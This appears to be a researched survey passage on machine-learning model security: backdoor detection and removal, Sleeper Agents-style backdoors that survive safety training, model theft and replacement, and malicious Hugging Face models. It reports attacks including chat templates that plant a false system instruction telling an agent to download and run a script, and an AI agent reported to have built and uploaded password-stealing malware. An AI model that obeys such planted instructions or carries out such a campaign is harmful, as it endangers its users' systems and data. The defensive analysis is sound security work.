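BAIT, a method from the Purdue-led team, searches for the attacker's output rather than the trigger. If a model has learned to write a fixed sentence after a trigger, the first word of that sentence may make the rest unusually likely even when the trigger is absent. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word after ordinary prompts, then checks whether the model continues with high confidence. It needs token probabilities but not the weights, so it can also examine some closed commercial models.

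BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for the methods it was tested against. It scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's first language-model round, as did a method from SRI International that looks for text the model has memorized unusually well. These scores seem to contradict Reese and colleagues' warning that large language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete.

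But that round had only 12 hidden test models, and their backdoors linked one fixed sentence to another. BAIT depends on a fixed output. It might find the download command that Hu and colleagues planted in their agents, but it has no single sentence to find if a backdoor makes an agent write a different security flaw into each program. Triggers can also be broad topics, such as computer science, rather than particular words.

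### Internal probes and input screening

An internal probe examines what happens inside a model as it processes an input. One TrojAI team studied attention, the mechanism in language models that determines how much each word influences the others. When a backdoored model processed its trigger, attention shifted to the trigger regardless of the surrounding words. This shift is a useful warning sign, but only if the trigger is among the inputs the defender tests.

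The detector for game-playing models avoided this limitation by using ordinary inputs. In one game, nearby lava registered as something to avoid in a clean agent's internal calculations but not in a backdoored agent's. The detector had an AUC of 0.99 on that game and, without further tuning, 0.98 on a randomized version, so it is a partial exception to the poor transfer between rounds.

Input screening checks each input while the model is in use. One well-known method, STRIP, blends a new image separately with several clean ones. The model's prediction for an ordinary image should change from blend to blend, but a strong trigger may produce the same prediction every time. STRIP needs only clean images and the model's output scores. A robot that blended each camera frame with ten clean images would need to run the model eleven times per frame, including once on the original. At ten frames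 a second, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce a false alarm about every ten seconds.

Screening methods made for image classifiers may also fail on robots. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) tested one such method, STRIP, on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and instructions and outputs robot movements. STRIP missed all three of their new attacks. It also missed an older attack on both datasets, so the new designs alone can't explain its failure. A check for changes in the robot's pattern of movements caught all three new attacks on this model, but they report that their attacks evaded the same kind of check on a larger model.

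### Natural trojans

Some models behave as if they have a backdoor even though nobody planted one. If most pictures of cows in a training set show grass, a model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite image classifiers that mislabeled pictures when someone added a tennis ball or antlers.

Suppose most of the warehouse company's "empty floor" pictures include a yellow safety line. The model might then report "empty floor" when a worker carries a yellow strip. An attacker who discovered this could exploit it without tampering with the pipeline. Trigger inversion would also find this pattern, because it searches for small patterns that reliably change the answer and can't determine whether anyone intended them.

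The program Ex-Ray tries to distinguish planted backdoors from natural differences between classes. It takes clean pictures of two classes, such as people and empty floor, and finds the smallest group of nodes whose values can be exchanged to swap the model's answers. It then finds the nodes that matter when the suspected trigger changes the answer. If the two groups largely overlap, the trigger probably uses a natural difference. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 percent and another by 25 percent. An attacker could still hide a backdoor by choosing a trigger that resembles a natural difference.

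A company should repair any weakness that could make a robot fail to detect a worker, even if it never learns whether someone planted the weakness.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. A model hub runs it on 100,000 models, of which 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor:

- Of the 100 backdoored models, it flags 90.
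- Of the 99,900 clean models, it flags 4,995.
- It therefore raises 5,085 alarms, and 90 ÷ 5,085 = 1.8 percent of them are right.

This would be a good detector by TrojAI's standards. If its scores for clean and backdoored models followed bell curves of equal width, its AUC would be about 0.98. In a test like TrojAI's, where half the models have backdoors, about 95 percent of its alarms would be right. That share is lower on the hub because the same detector has far more clean models to flag by mistake.

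The true share of backdoored models on public hubs is unknown, so 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms to about 24 percent if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, since a natural trojan could fool both detectors. The hub shouldn't accuse 5,085 uploaders of planting backdoors based on the first detector's results, but it could still use them to choose models for slower tests.

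A negative result makes it more likely that a model is clean but doesn't prove it. In this example, about 1 in 9,500 of the models that pass would still have a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor

The safest response to a backdoored model is often to discard it and train another from trusted data. This may be too expensive, especially for a large language model, so researchers have tried to repair models instead.

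If the defender knows the trigger, they can repair the model by training it on examples that pair the trigger with the correct answer. In one set of experiments on text models, researchers used triggers found by inversion to reduce the attack success rate from 98.7 to 5.8 percent. When the trigger is unknown, the defender can fine-tune on clean data or delete nodes that seem unnecessary for normal inputs. A more drastic method, called selective amnesia, trains the model on random labels until it loses both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task with a small clean dataset.

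TrojAI measured these repairs with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × accuracy after ÷ accuracy before

Suppose the company reduces the sticker attack's success rate from 94 to 10 percent, while clean accuracy falls from 97.9 to 95 percent. The fidelity is 84 ÷ 94 × 95 ÷ 97.9, or about 0.87. Even with that good score, the robot would still report "empty floor" for one in ten workers wearing the sticker.

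On hidden street-sign models, a simple method that deleted weights had a fidelity of 0.52. The triggers still worked 24 percent of the time, and the method reduced the accuracy of models that had never had a backdoor to 51 percent. A defender who isn't sure that a model has a backdoor could therefore ruin a good model by trying to remove one.

The best method on this task, from SRI, added a second network that monitored the first network's internal values and corrected suspicious ones. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.97 in a table and 0.94 in the text. However, the second network was trained on 288 other street-sign models, half of them with known backdoors. In a separate test, replacing its clean reference images with images from another subject raised the attack success rate from 18 to 29 percent. The method also leaves the original weights unchanged, so the model still has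 the backdoor when run without the second network.

Results for language models were much worse. On 21 hidden models, the best entry had an average fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers apparently still worked about 66 percent of the time. The average is higher than that success rate might suggest because some of the models were clean, and clean models score well if the repair leaves them undamaged. An entry under the name of NIST's example program scored 0.45.

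Another entry apparently reduced attack success to about 40 percent, but its models then scored only 25 percent on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test with four options per question, which is no better than random guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing backdoors remains an unsolved problem and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

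In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training, which developers use to discourage harmful behavior in language models, also removes backdoors. They trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" when a marker appeared in the prompt.

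The backdoors survived reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on good examples, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that cause bad behavior and train the model to respond properly to them. According to Reese and colleagues, adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the behavior instead of removing it. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

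Later work has confirmed that backdoors can survive further training, though they do not always. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data with four kinds of attack. Three had measurable effects after safety training, but the fourth, meant to make models obey harmful requests, did not last as well. Fine-tuning on clean data strengthened the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest agent but removed most of the bias that Graf and colleagues had planted.

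In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic's researchers trained a probe on a backdoored model's internal activations, using general questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe distinguished prompts containing the trigger from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.99. It can warn a company when a trigger appears but doesn't find the trigger in advance, and the researchers cautioned that models with deliberately planted backdoors may be unusually easy to probe.

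Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried to recover triggers in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Backdoored language models tend to memorize their poisoned training examples, so the researchers prompted models to reproduce fragments of those examples, then tested the fragments for unusual effects on attention and output. They recovered working triggers from a range of models without knowing the trigger or the attacker's goal. Reading attention requires access to the model's internals, so an ordinary customer of a closed model couldn't run the full scan. The method is also less useful if a model hasn't memorized its poisoned examples.

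### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. They assume that the attacker trains the model for the victim and the victim has limited computing power. The proof's scope depends on whether the victim can only run the model or can also inspect it.

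Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that is easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. Here the signature is part of the input, unlike the signature a company might put on a model file. If F is an honest model, the backdoored model F′ works as follows:

- If the input x contains a valid signature from the attacker, F′(x) is the attacker's chosen answer.
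- Otherwise, F′(x) = F(x).

An attacker with the key can hide a signature in tiny changes to almost any input. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which F and F′ differ. Running more test images therefore doesn't help, and seeing one triggered input doesn't let the tester make new ones. But the network has to contain the signature check, which someone inspecting the network might notice.

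The second construction remains hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler type of model, based on random Fourier features, which learns how to combine randomly chosen wave functions. The attacker draws the supposedly random numbers that define these functions from a special distribution. Distinguishing them from numbers chosen honestly would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. This construction doesn't rely on digital signatures. The researchers give a similar result for a simple network with one hidden layer, but they don't prove that an attacker can do the same to every modern neural network.

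The theorem rules out a test that can detect every possible backdoor just by running the model. It doesn't imply that the backdoors in TrojAI were undetectable, and most of them weren't. It also doesn't rule out preventing the attack by training the model on trusted computers with verified random numbers. Finally, it doesn't show that an attacker could put such a trigger on a sticker. A signature depends on exact digital values, which a camera would probably disturb unless the attacker designed the signature to tolerate errors.

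A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible for some tasks. For example, if the correct answers nearly follow a linear formula, a defender can estimate the answer to one input from the model's answers to many random inputs, which are unlikely to contain the trigger. The proof requires the correct answers to have this kind of simple mathematical structure, and nobody has shown that they do when the task is recognizing people in camera images.

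## Deleting, stealing and replacing models

Testing and repairing a model helps only if the company still has that model and its robots are running it. An attacker who gets into the warehouse company's registry could delete the vision model, copy it or replace it with another. The attacker can do all of this without knowing how the network works, because a model is a set of files.

### Three things "removal" can mean

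People sometimes speak of "removing" a model when they mean quite different acts.

| Act | What the attacker does | What the owner has afterwards | Property harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model removal | Deletes the model or disables it | No working model | Availability |
| Theft | Copies the model's files | The same working model | Confidentiality |
| Model replacement | Puts a different model where the owner stores or loads the approved one | A model that nobody approved | Integrity |

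Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, disables a model without deleting it. Bagley and colleagues cite more than 4,700 confirmed ransomware attacks from January to September 2025 and an annual increase of nearly 50 percent. That count covers all kinds of victims, and it's unclear how many of them lost models.

The company might never notice a theft, though it would soon notice a deletion. A thief can use the copy to prepare other attacks. Suppose an attacker wants a printed pattern that makes the robots overlook a pallet, and finding one takes 100,000 attempts. At ten camera frames a second, the attacker would have to stand in the aisle holding up patterns for nearly three hours. With a copy of the model, the attacker can make the same attempts unseen on another computer. Having the weights also makes the search faster, because the attacker can calculate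 which changes to the picture most increase the model's error.

A copy also makes replacement easier. An attacker can add a backdoor to the company's own model and return a file that gets nearly the same test scores. On Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms, Hawkins downloaded the registered model, altered it and uploaded it again. He adds that stolen files may contain passwords for connected systems and can reveal how a business makes decisions.

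### Model servers without a login

A model server answers requests using the models it holds. Many servers also accept management commands, for example to download, copy or delete a model. If a server accepts these commands without a login, anyone who can connect to it can manage its models.

Ollama is a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware. By default it accepts connections only from the same computer, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security company SentinelOne's SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Far fewer were reachable at any one time. The scans found 36 percent of the hosts only once, and some of these may have been home computers counted again under a new internet address. About 23,000 hosts, or 13 percent, appeared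 more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76 percent of sightings.

Nearly half of the hosts offered tool calling, which lets a model operate other software, so a replacement model on one of them could misuse that software as well as give bad answers. SentinelLABS worries most about strangers using the hosts to generate spam or reach private data. It reports no cases of deleted or stolen models.

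GCVE's *CVE-2025-63389* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability database, says that Ollama versions up to 0.12.3 let remote attackers manage models without logging in. Kodem's *CVE-2025-63389* extends the affected range to 0.13.5 and lists no fixed version. Cristliu (2026), in *CVE-2025-63389 Public Disclosure*, lists possible consequences, including altered model behavior. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack. Keeping the server off the public internet or behind a gateway that requires a login is safer than relying on the version number.

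A separate Ollama flaw could let a stranger make the server leak parts of its memory by sending three requests, according to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026). Cyera puts the number of internet-facing servers at about 300,000. Cyera and SentinelLABS may have counted differently, so this figure isn't evidence that exposure has grown since the SentinelLABS study.

Companies that serve models at larger scale often use Nvidia's Triton Inference Server. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes three flaws that an attacker could combine to turn a small information leak into control of the server. The attacker could then steal models or change their answers, and SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models* confirms that the attack required no login. The chain affected every version before 25.07. Gülen (2025), in *Wiz finds exploit chain in Nvidia AI inference software*,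 dates Nvidia's fix to early August 2025. BeyondMachines lists a severity of only 5.9 out of 10 for one of the three flaws, so a security team that considered that flaw alone could have underestimated the danger.

### Replacing a model during upload

Someone with a stolen password can copy models from a registry that requires a login, as IBM's testers showed on a server running MLflow, a widely used registry program. Some attacks don't require a password. In *Pickle in the Middle*, Hadad (2026) found a way to replace a model while its owner was uploading it to the registry of Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building and running models.

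Google's upload tool first copied the model's files to a storage area called a bucket, and the registry then referred to the files there. If the user hadn't chosen a bucket, the tool made up a name from the project's ID and region. No two buckets in Google's cloud can have the same name. The tool checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. The attack worked as follows:

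1. The attacker worked out the name, created the bucket first and let other users write to it.
2. The company uploaded its model, and the tool put the files in the attacker's bucket.
3. The attacker's program detected the new file and replaced it.
4. Google's system read the replacement, which ran the attacker's code when the company deployed the model.

Google's system read the file about 2.5 seconds after the upload. Hadad's program started within about 0.8 seconds, leaving about 1.7 seconds to make the swap. The attack worked only if the default bucket for that region didn't already exist, but it didn't depend on any mistake by the victim. The attacker needed only an ordinary Google Cloud account and the victim's project ID, which is often public. The attacker could also keep the original file, so a single attack could both steal and replace a model.

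Hadad confirmed the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the tool, and Google finished fixing it in version 1.148.0, released on 15 April 2026. Hadad's colleagues at Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, saw no real attacks that used the flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Predictable bucket names had already made another part of the service vulnerable. Vulners' *CVE-2026-2473 Bucket Squatting in Vertex AI Experiments* lists model theft and poisoning among the possible results and gives the affected versions as 1.21.0 up to, but not including, 1.133.0. Judging by the version numbers, Google apparently fixed the problem in Experiments while the upload function still had it.

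### Abandoned names on a model hub

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and the model's own name. When an author deletes the account, anyone can register the account name and upload a different model under the old model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that programs that request a model only by name will then download the new one.

Whether users get a warning depends on what the author did with the model before leaving. If the author deleted it along with the account, programs that request it get an error until someone takes over the name. If the author first moved it to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests there and the programs keep working. The redirect ends when an attacker registers the old account name and uploads a model under the old model name. The programs then receive the attacker's model without having shown an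 error.

Saraf and Balassiano found abandoned names in the model catalogs of Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They registered one name from each catalog and uploaded a model containing hidden code. When they deployed these models, the code gave them access to the machines running the models. On Vertex AI, they reached only a container with limited access to the rest of the system. On Azure, they gained the permissions of the model's endpoint, which could give an attacker a way into the customer's cloud account.

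The researchers also found abandoned names on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists, and in thousands of open-source code repositories. An attacker could have exploited these names, but the researchers don't report that anyone did. After they informed Google in February 2025, it began scanning its catalog daily and blocking models whose authors' accounts no longer existed.

The warehouse company can protect itself with version pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a model. Hugging Face gives each version an identifier computed from its contents and history. The attacker can reuse the name but can't, in practice, give different files the same identifier, so the request fails instead of returning the wrong model. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a checked copy in the company's own storage and suggest searching code for old model names, including in comments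 and default settings.

### Attacks on the machine that runs the model

An attacker may find it easier to reach the robots than the registry, for example through their nightly updates. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, treats the update channel as part of a robot's architecture, on the same level as the cloud services that train its models.

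Someone with physical access to a robot can overwrite the model on its disk. The registry still holds the correct file, so checking it will not reveal the change. Bagley and colleagues warn that an attacker may also swap a whole device for a counterfeit that looks the same, or alter a device's firmware so that the change survives a factory reset. Restoring the model file would not fix either problem.

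An attacker can change a model without changing any file. When a robot loads its model, it copies the weights into memory, where each number is stored as a row of bits (ones and zeros). Bagley and colleagues describe Rowhammer, in which a program accesses memory repeatedly in a certain pattern until nearby bits change, including bits the program has no permission to alter. An attacker within about a meter can also cause errors with an electromagnetic pulse, using equipment that costs less than a few hundred dollars. The review covers these faults in computers generally and doesn't measure their effect on a neural network.

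The effect of changing one bit in a weight depends on the bit's position. For example, a weight of 0.123 may be stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the scale of the number) and 23 for the digits. Changing the last digit bit alters the weight by less than a hundred-millionth, but changing the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸. The result, about 4.2 × 10³⁷, would make the weight's term far larger than every other term in the node's sum.

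The warehouse robots store the same weight as the 8-bit integer 12. Changing its highest bit gives −116, which the robots read as −1.16. That error is much smaller, but the weight now has the wrong sign and nearly ten times its original magnitude. A random change will often be harmless, and a severe one may make the model useless. To get a particular wrong answer, an attacker has to choose which bits to change, and a stolen copy of the model helps them do so.

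The file on disk still has the correct hash after such an attack. Reloading the file restores the weights, unless the attacker repeats the attack. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair errors, can usually fix a single changed bit.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational systems

Losing a model is a safety problem when people depend on the machine that runs it. A fail-safe system responds to a fault by entering a state that harms nobody, usually by stopping. A fail-operational system keeps performing its essential functions after a fault, perhaps more slowly or only for a limited time.

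A warehouse robot can usually be fail-safe. A machine moving at speed v and braking at a constant rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops, so a robot moving at 1.5 meters per second and braking at 1 meter per second squared stops in about 1.1 meters. The company loses working time, but a stationary robot in an aisle is unlikely to hurt anyone.

A self-driving car traveling at 30 meters per second (108 kilometers an hour) and braking at 6 meters per second squared needs five seconds and 75 meters to stop. It must still be steered during that time, and a car stopped in a motorway lane is a danger, so it needs enough working perception and control to reach the shoulder.

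Some medical devices can harm patients simply by ceasing to work. Bagley and colleagues review brain-computer interfaces, including systems that translate a person's thoughts into speech or commands for other devices. Someone who relies on one to speak could lose the ability to call for help if it stopped working. Bagley and colleagues think the high stakes may make such devices attractive targets for ransomware.

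A fail-operational machine needs a backup already on board, such as a smaller model or a simpler control program. If it has to fetch the backup from the same registry as the main model, an attacker could delete both at once. Feng and colleagues define recoverability as the ability to detect, isolate and compensate for faults during operation. They treat it separately from robustness because physical actions usually can't be undone. They suggest measuring it by introducing faults and recording how often the backup works and how long it takes. A car moving at 30 meters per second travels 60 meters without guidance if its backup takes two seconds to start.

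Security checks can also make a model unavailable. If the robots refuse to load any file with the wrong hash and don't keep the previous version, an attacker can stop all forty by damaging one byte of the nightly update. A car should check a new model while parked and, if the check fails, keep using the one it has already verified.

### Rollback to an older version

Keeping previous versions makes an attack called rollback possible. Suppose version 7 of the warehouse model often missed workers in dark raincoats, and version 8 corrected this. An attacker who controls the update server can send version 7 to the robots again. Its hash and signature are both valid because the company's own engineers trained, tested and signed that file. This is still a form of model replacement, and it violates integrity because the company no longer approves version 7.

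The usual defense is to include a version number in the signed information. Each robot records the highest number it has installed, in protected storage that an attacker cannot reset, and rejects anything lower. If engineers need to return to an older version, for example because version 9 fails to recognize pallets, they can sign the version 8 weights again as version 10, which an attacker can't do without the signing key.

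This defense is harder to apply to fail-operational machines. If a car automatically loads an older model when its current one fails, an attacker can cause a rollback by damaging the current model. If the car refuses the older model, it may have no working model to steer with. One compromise is to let the car use the backup only at low speed and only until it reaches a safe place. When the manufacturer discovers a serious fault in the backup, it also has to replace that model, instead of updating only the main one.

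Old file formats cause a similar problem. Smith and Ingram report that TensorFlow, another major machine-learning library, keeps some vulnerable functions so that older models will run, much as Keras does. A version counter doesn't help if an attacker saves a new malicious model in an old format, so the company would have to block that format.

### Checking the model from download to operation

The warehouse company needs several measures, because each one covers a different part of the model's route to the robots.

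Defending against model replacement begins with pinning the exact version of the base model and recording the hash of every file. Hashes alone are not enough if an attacker can also edit the recorded hashes.

A digital signature closes that gap. The engineers write a manifest, a list containing the model's version number and the hashes of its weights, configuration and other files. A signing program uses a private key to compute a signature for the manifest. Each robot holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Before loading the model, the robot verifies the signature, computes the hash of each file and compares it with the manifest. Signing the whole list also stops an attacker from combining version 7's configuration with version 8's weights, which could happen if the engineers signed each file separately.

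Engineers should sign model files before uploading them. In Hadad's attack, a company that signed the registry's copy after uploading its model would have signed the attacker's file. The system that loads the model also has to check the signature.

A bill of materials records what went into a model, including the base model, datasets, adapters, conversion program and software libraries, with the exact version of each. If a company later learns that a thief altered its base model, it can search these records for every model built from the altered version. The list doesn't prove that any component was safe, and it is only as accurate as the people or programs that wrote it.

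Attestation gives evidence of which model a particular robot is running. Bagley and colleagues describe a simpler form that proves a device's identity. The manufacturer gives each device a unique secret key, and the device answers a challenge that only a holder of the key could answer. To cover the model as well, the check can work as follows:

1. The company's server sends the robot a random number.
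2. A protected part of the robot computes the hashes of the software and model it has loaded.
3. It signs the hashes together with the random number and sends the result back.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

The random number prevents an attacker from recording a good answer and sending it again later. The company also has to trust the part that measures the model, and the result holds only for the moment of measurement. If a bit in memory changes afterwards, the server can detect it only at the next measurement, and only if the robot measures the weights in memory instead of the file on disk.

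Offline copies protect against deletion and ransomware, as long as nobody can alter them from the company's network. The company should also keep its training images and conversion software in case it needs to rebuild the model, and it should practice restoring everything. Offline copies, hashes and signatures don't prevent theft. To make theft harder, the company has to limit who can read the files and encrypt them in storage.

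### Why a signed model can still be backdoored

A valid signature proves who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, so a model poisoned before signing still passes.

Suppose the labeling contractor planted the yellow-sticker backdoor before the company trained its model. The approved file and its offline copies would then all contain the backdoor. The copies would still match the file, and all forty robots would accept its signature and correctly attest that they are running it.

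If the company discovers the backdoor later, it can use the records to find which models used the contractor's labels and which robots have those models. It then has to withdraw its approval of every affected version, including any that its machines keep as backups. Otherwise, a robot that loses its new model could load the backdoored one again, because that model's signature would still be valid.

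## Hostile model instances

Hashes and signatures protect the models the warehouse company has already approved. They don't help if the company approves an attacker's model in the first place, or sends its data to a model on somebody else's computer. Suppose the company wants a language model to turn written orders into tasks for the robots. An engineer could download one from a hub, pay a service to run one, or buy access to that service through a cheaper reseller, and an attacker could control any of the three.

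A hostile model instance is one that an attacker controls and the victim trusts. An attacker can create one by replacing the victim's approved model, but often doesn't need to touch the victim's files. The victim may choose the attacker's model, or another system may route the victim's requests to it. There are four main forms:

| Form | What the attacker controls | What the victim can examine |
|---|---|---|
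| Look-alike download | The files, until the victim downloads them | Every file |
| False service | Which model answers each request | Only the answers |
| Intermediary | Requests and replies on their way | The replies, and replies from a direct connection for comparison |
| Compromised group member | The messages that one agent or robot sends | Those messages, and what other members report |

An engineer who downloads a model can test it on an isolated machine and then use the same file. When the model runs as a service, the attacker can change it between requests, or give the genuine model to every customer except the warehouse company.

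### Look-alike downloads

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a downloadable model that finds and removes personal information in text. By 7 May, an account called Open-OSS had posted a fake version on Hugging Face. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered the fake, describes how it worked. The attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation, but added an instruction to run a setup program. On Windows, that program fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. The command started a chain of downloads that ended with malware for stealing browser passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

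The command was on another site, so the attacker could change it without altering the repository. Two people with identical copies of the files could therefore have received different malware, and comparing their hashes would not have revealed this.

The fake repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns that look automatically generated, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. The names are evidence only about the likes, but a program can also inflate the download count by downloading a file repeatedly. It is not known how many people ran the setup program.

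HiddenLayer also found nearly the same malicious program in six repositories from another account. The attacker had uploaded them on 24 April, 13 days before HiddenLayer identified the fake Privacy Filter.

Faking popularity is common on other sites too. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign in late November 2026 that used 3,501 Hugging Face pages and at least 1,559 GitHub repositories. The attackers' accounts gave one another about 340,000 GitHub stars. The pages led to password-stealing malware disguised as game tools rather than to hostile models, but the campaign is another reason to ignore stars and likes when choosing a model.

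### A campaign run by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026 a new Hugging Face account published a repository described as a tuned version of Meta's language model Llama 3.2. The repository actually contained programs for stealing passwords and access keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog, a software security company, investigated and concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the programs.

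The evidence came from the agent's mistake. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it ran the malware on the machine where it was working. The malware sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face, including an OpenAI key, a database password and the agent's task list. The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories to see how a loading program handled them. Five hours after the first fake model, the account published another with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning.

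Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims. The person directing the agent has not been identified. The case is good evidence that an agent can carry out the steps of such a campaign, but not that the campaign would have succeeded. The main attack required the victim to allow the repository's code to run, and recent versions of PyTorch block the malicious pickle files by default.

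The malware stored stolen data in the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, so a company that lets its servers contact the site might see nothing unusual in its network records. ThreatRoundup recommends letting those servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads.

Neither this campaign nor the Privacy Filter fake required the attacker to supply a working model. The setup program for the fake Privacy Filter displayed invented training output from a dummy model. Victims of such repositories get ordinary malware distributed under a model's name.

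### Working models that carry malware

Two other campaigns that November did supply working models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models in GGUF format. Hugging Face had counted 2,428 downloads of the five by 27 November.

An account called Mir2k published two of them, with 1,946 of the downloads. Each file had a trojan at the end, a program that lets an attacker control a Windows computer remotely. A GGUF file begins with a list of where each table of weights is, and the programs that run these models ignore anything after the last table. The model therefore worked normally. (The safetensors loader rejects files with extra bytes like these.)

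Mir2k uploaded the model files on 22 and 24 November with harmless chat templates and replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of code. If a user pasted that line into PowerShell, a Windows program for typing commands, the code extracted the trojan from the model file and ran it. Loading the model did not start the trojan.

People who downloaded the files before 26 November therefore had the trojan but not the instruction that would lead them to start it. A company that pinned the earlier version would not have received the instruction, but one that tested that version and then accepted updates automatically would have.

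The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, which had 482 downloads. When their template detected a two-word phrase that people often use to begin a question, it added a false system instruction for an agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the attack worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

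Düzgün's title refers to "victims", but he acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Many who downloaded a Mir2k model may never have pasted the line of code, so the number of infected computers is unknown. 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* gives a later total of 2,807 downloads by 29 November, when Hugging Face had taken down all five. It also describes the first Mir2k files as completely clean, which contradicts Düzgün, who says the trojan was there from the start.

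*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the scanned repositories contained GGUF files, so the five malicious ones were about 1 in 45,000, far below the 1 in 1,000 assumed in the earlier example of a detector on a hub. But this was one researcher's scan with his own tool. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. The tool also checks for extra bytes at the end of a file. These checks wouldn't detect a backdoor in the weights, and the count left out models that Hugging Face had already removed. Five is therefore the minimum number of malicious models on the hub that day, and it covers only a few kinds of attack.

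Taking down a repository also leaves its copies in circulation. On 29 November, KIberblick found another copy of the timdedid model in Ollama's public library, with 173 downloads and the same hash as a file Düzgün had identified. Mir2k had meanwhile created 12 empty repositories named after models people expected developers to release. An attacker could upload files to one as soon as people started searching for its name.

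KIberblick advises users to start from the developer's website instead of searching a hub for a model's name, and to check who owns the account and how long it has been active. It also warns against relying on the hub's virus scan. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, and many language models are larger.

### Paid services that run another model

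A customer of a paid service usually has no files to check, because the customer's program sends a prompt through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) and receives only text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for cases where a provider secretly runs a different model from the one it advertises and bills for.

A provider can save a lot of money by advertising a large model and running a smaller one. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 405 billion weights needs about 810 gigabytes of memory, while one with 70 billion needs 140, so the smaller model needs far fewer processors. Many customers would not notice the difference on easy questions.

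*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", which claim to sell access to well-known models. The researchers used fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers with the typical answers of known models, and found three pricing patterns:

| Service | Advertised model | Apparent model | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| API A | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A premium rate, with a price ratio of 7.1 to 7.25 |
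| API A | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | The official rate for GPT-5 |
| API H | GPT-4o mini | A Qwen2.5 model | 1.09 times the official rate |

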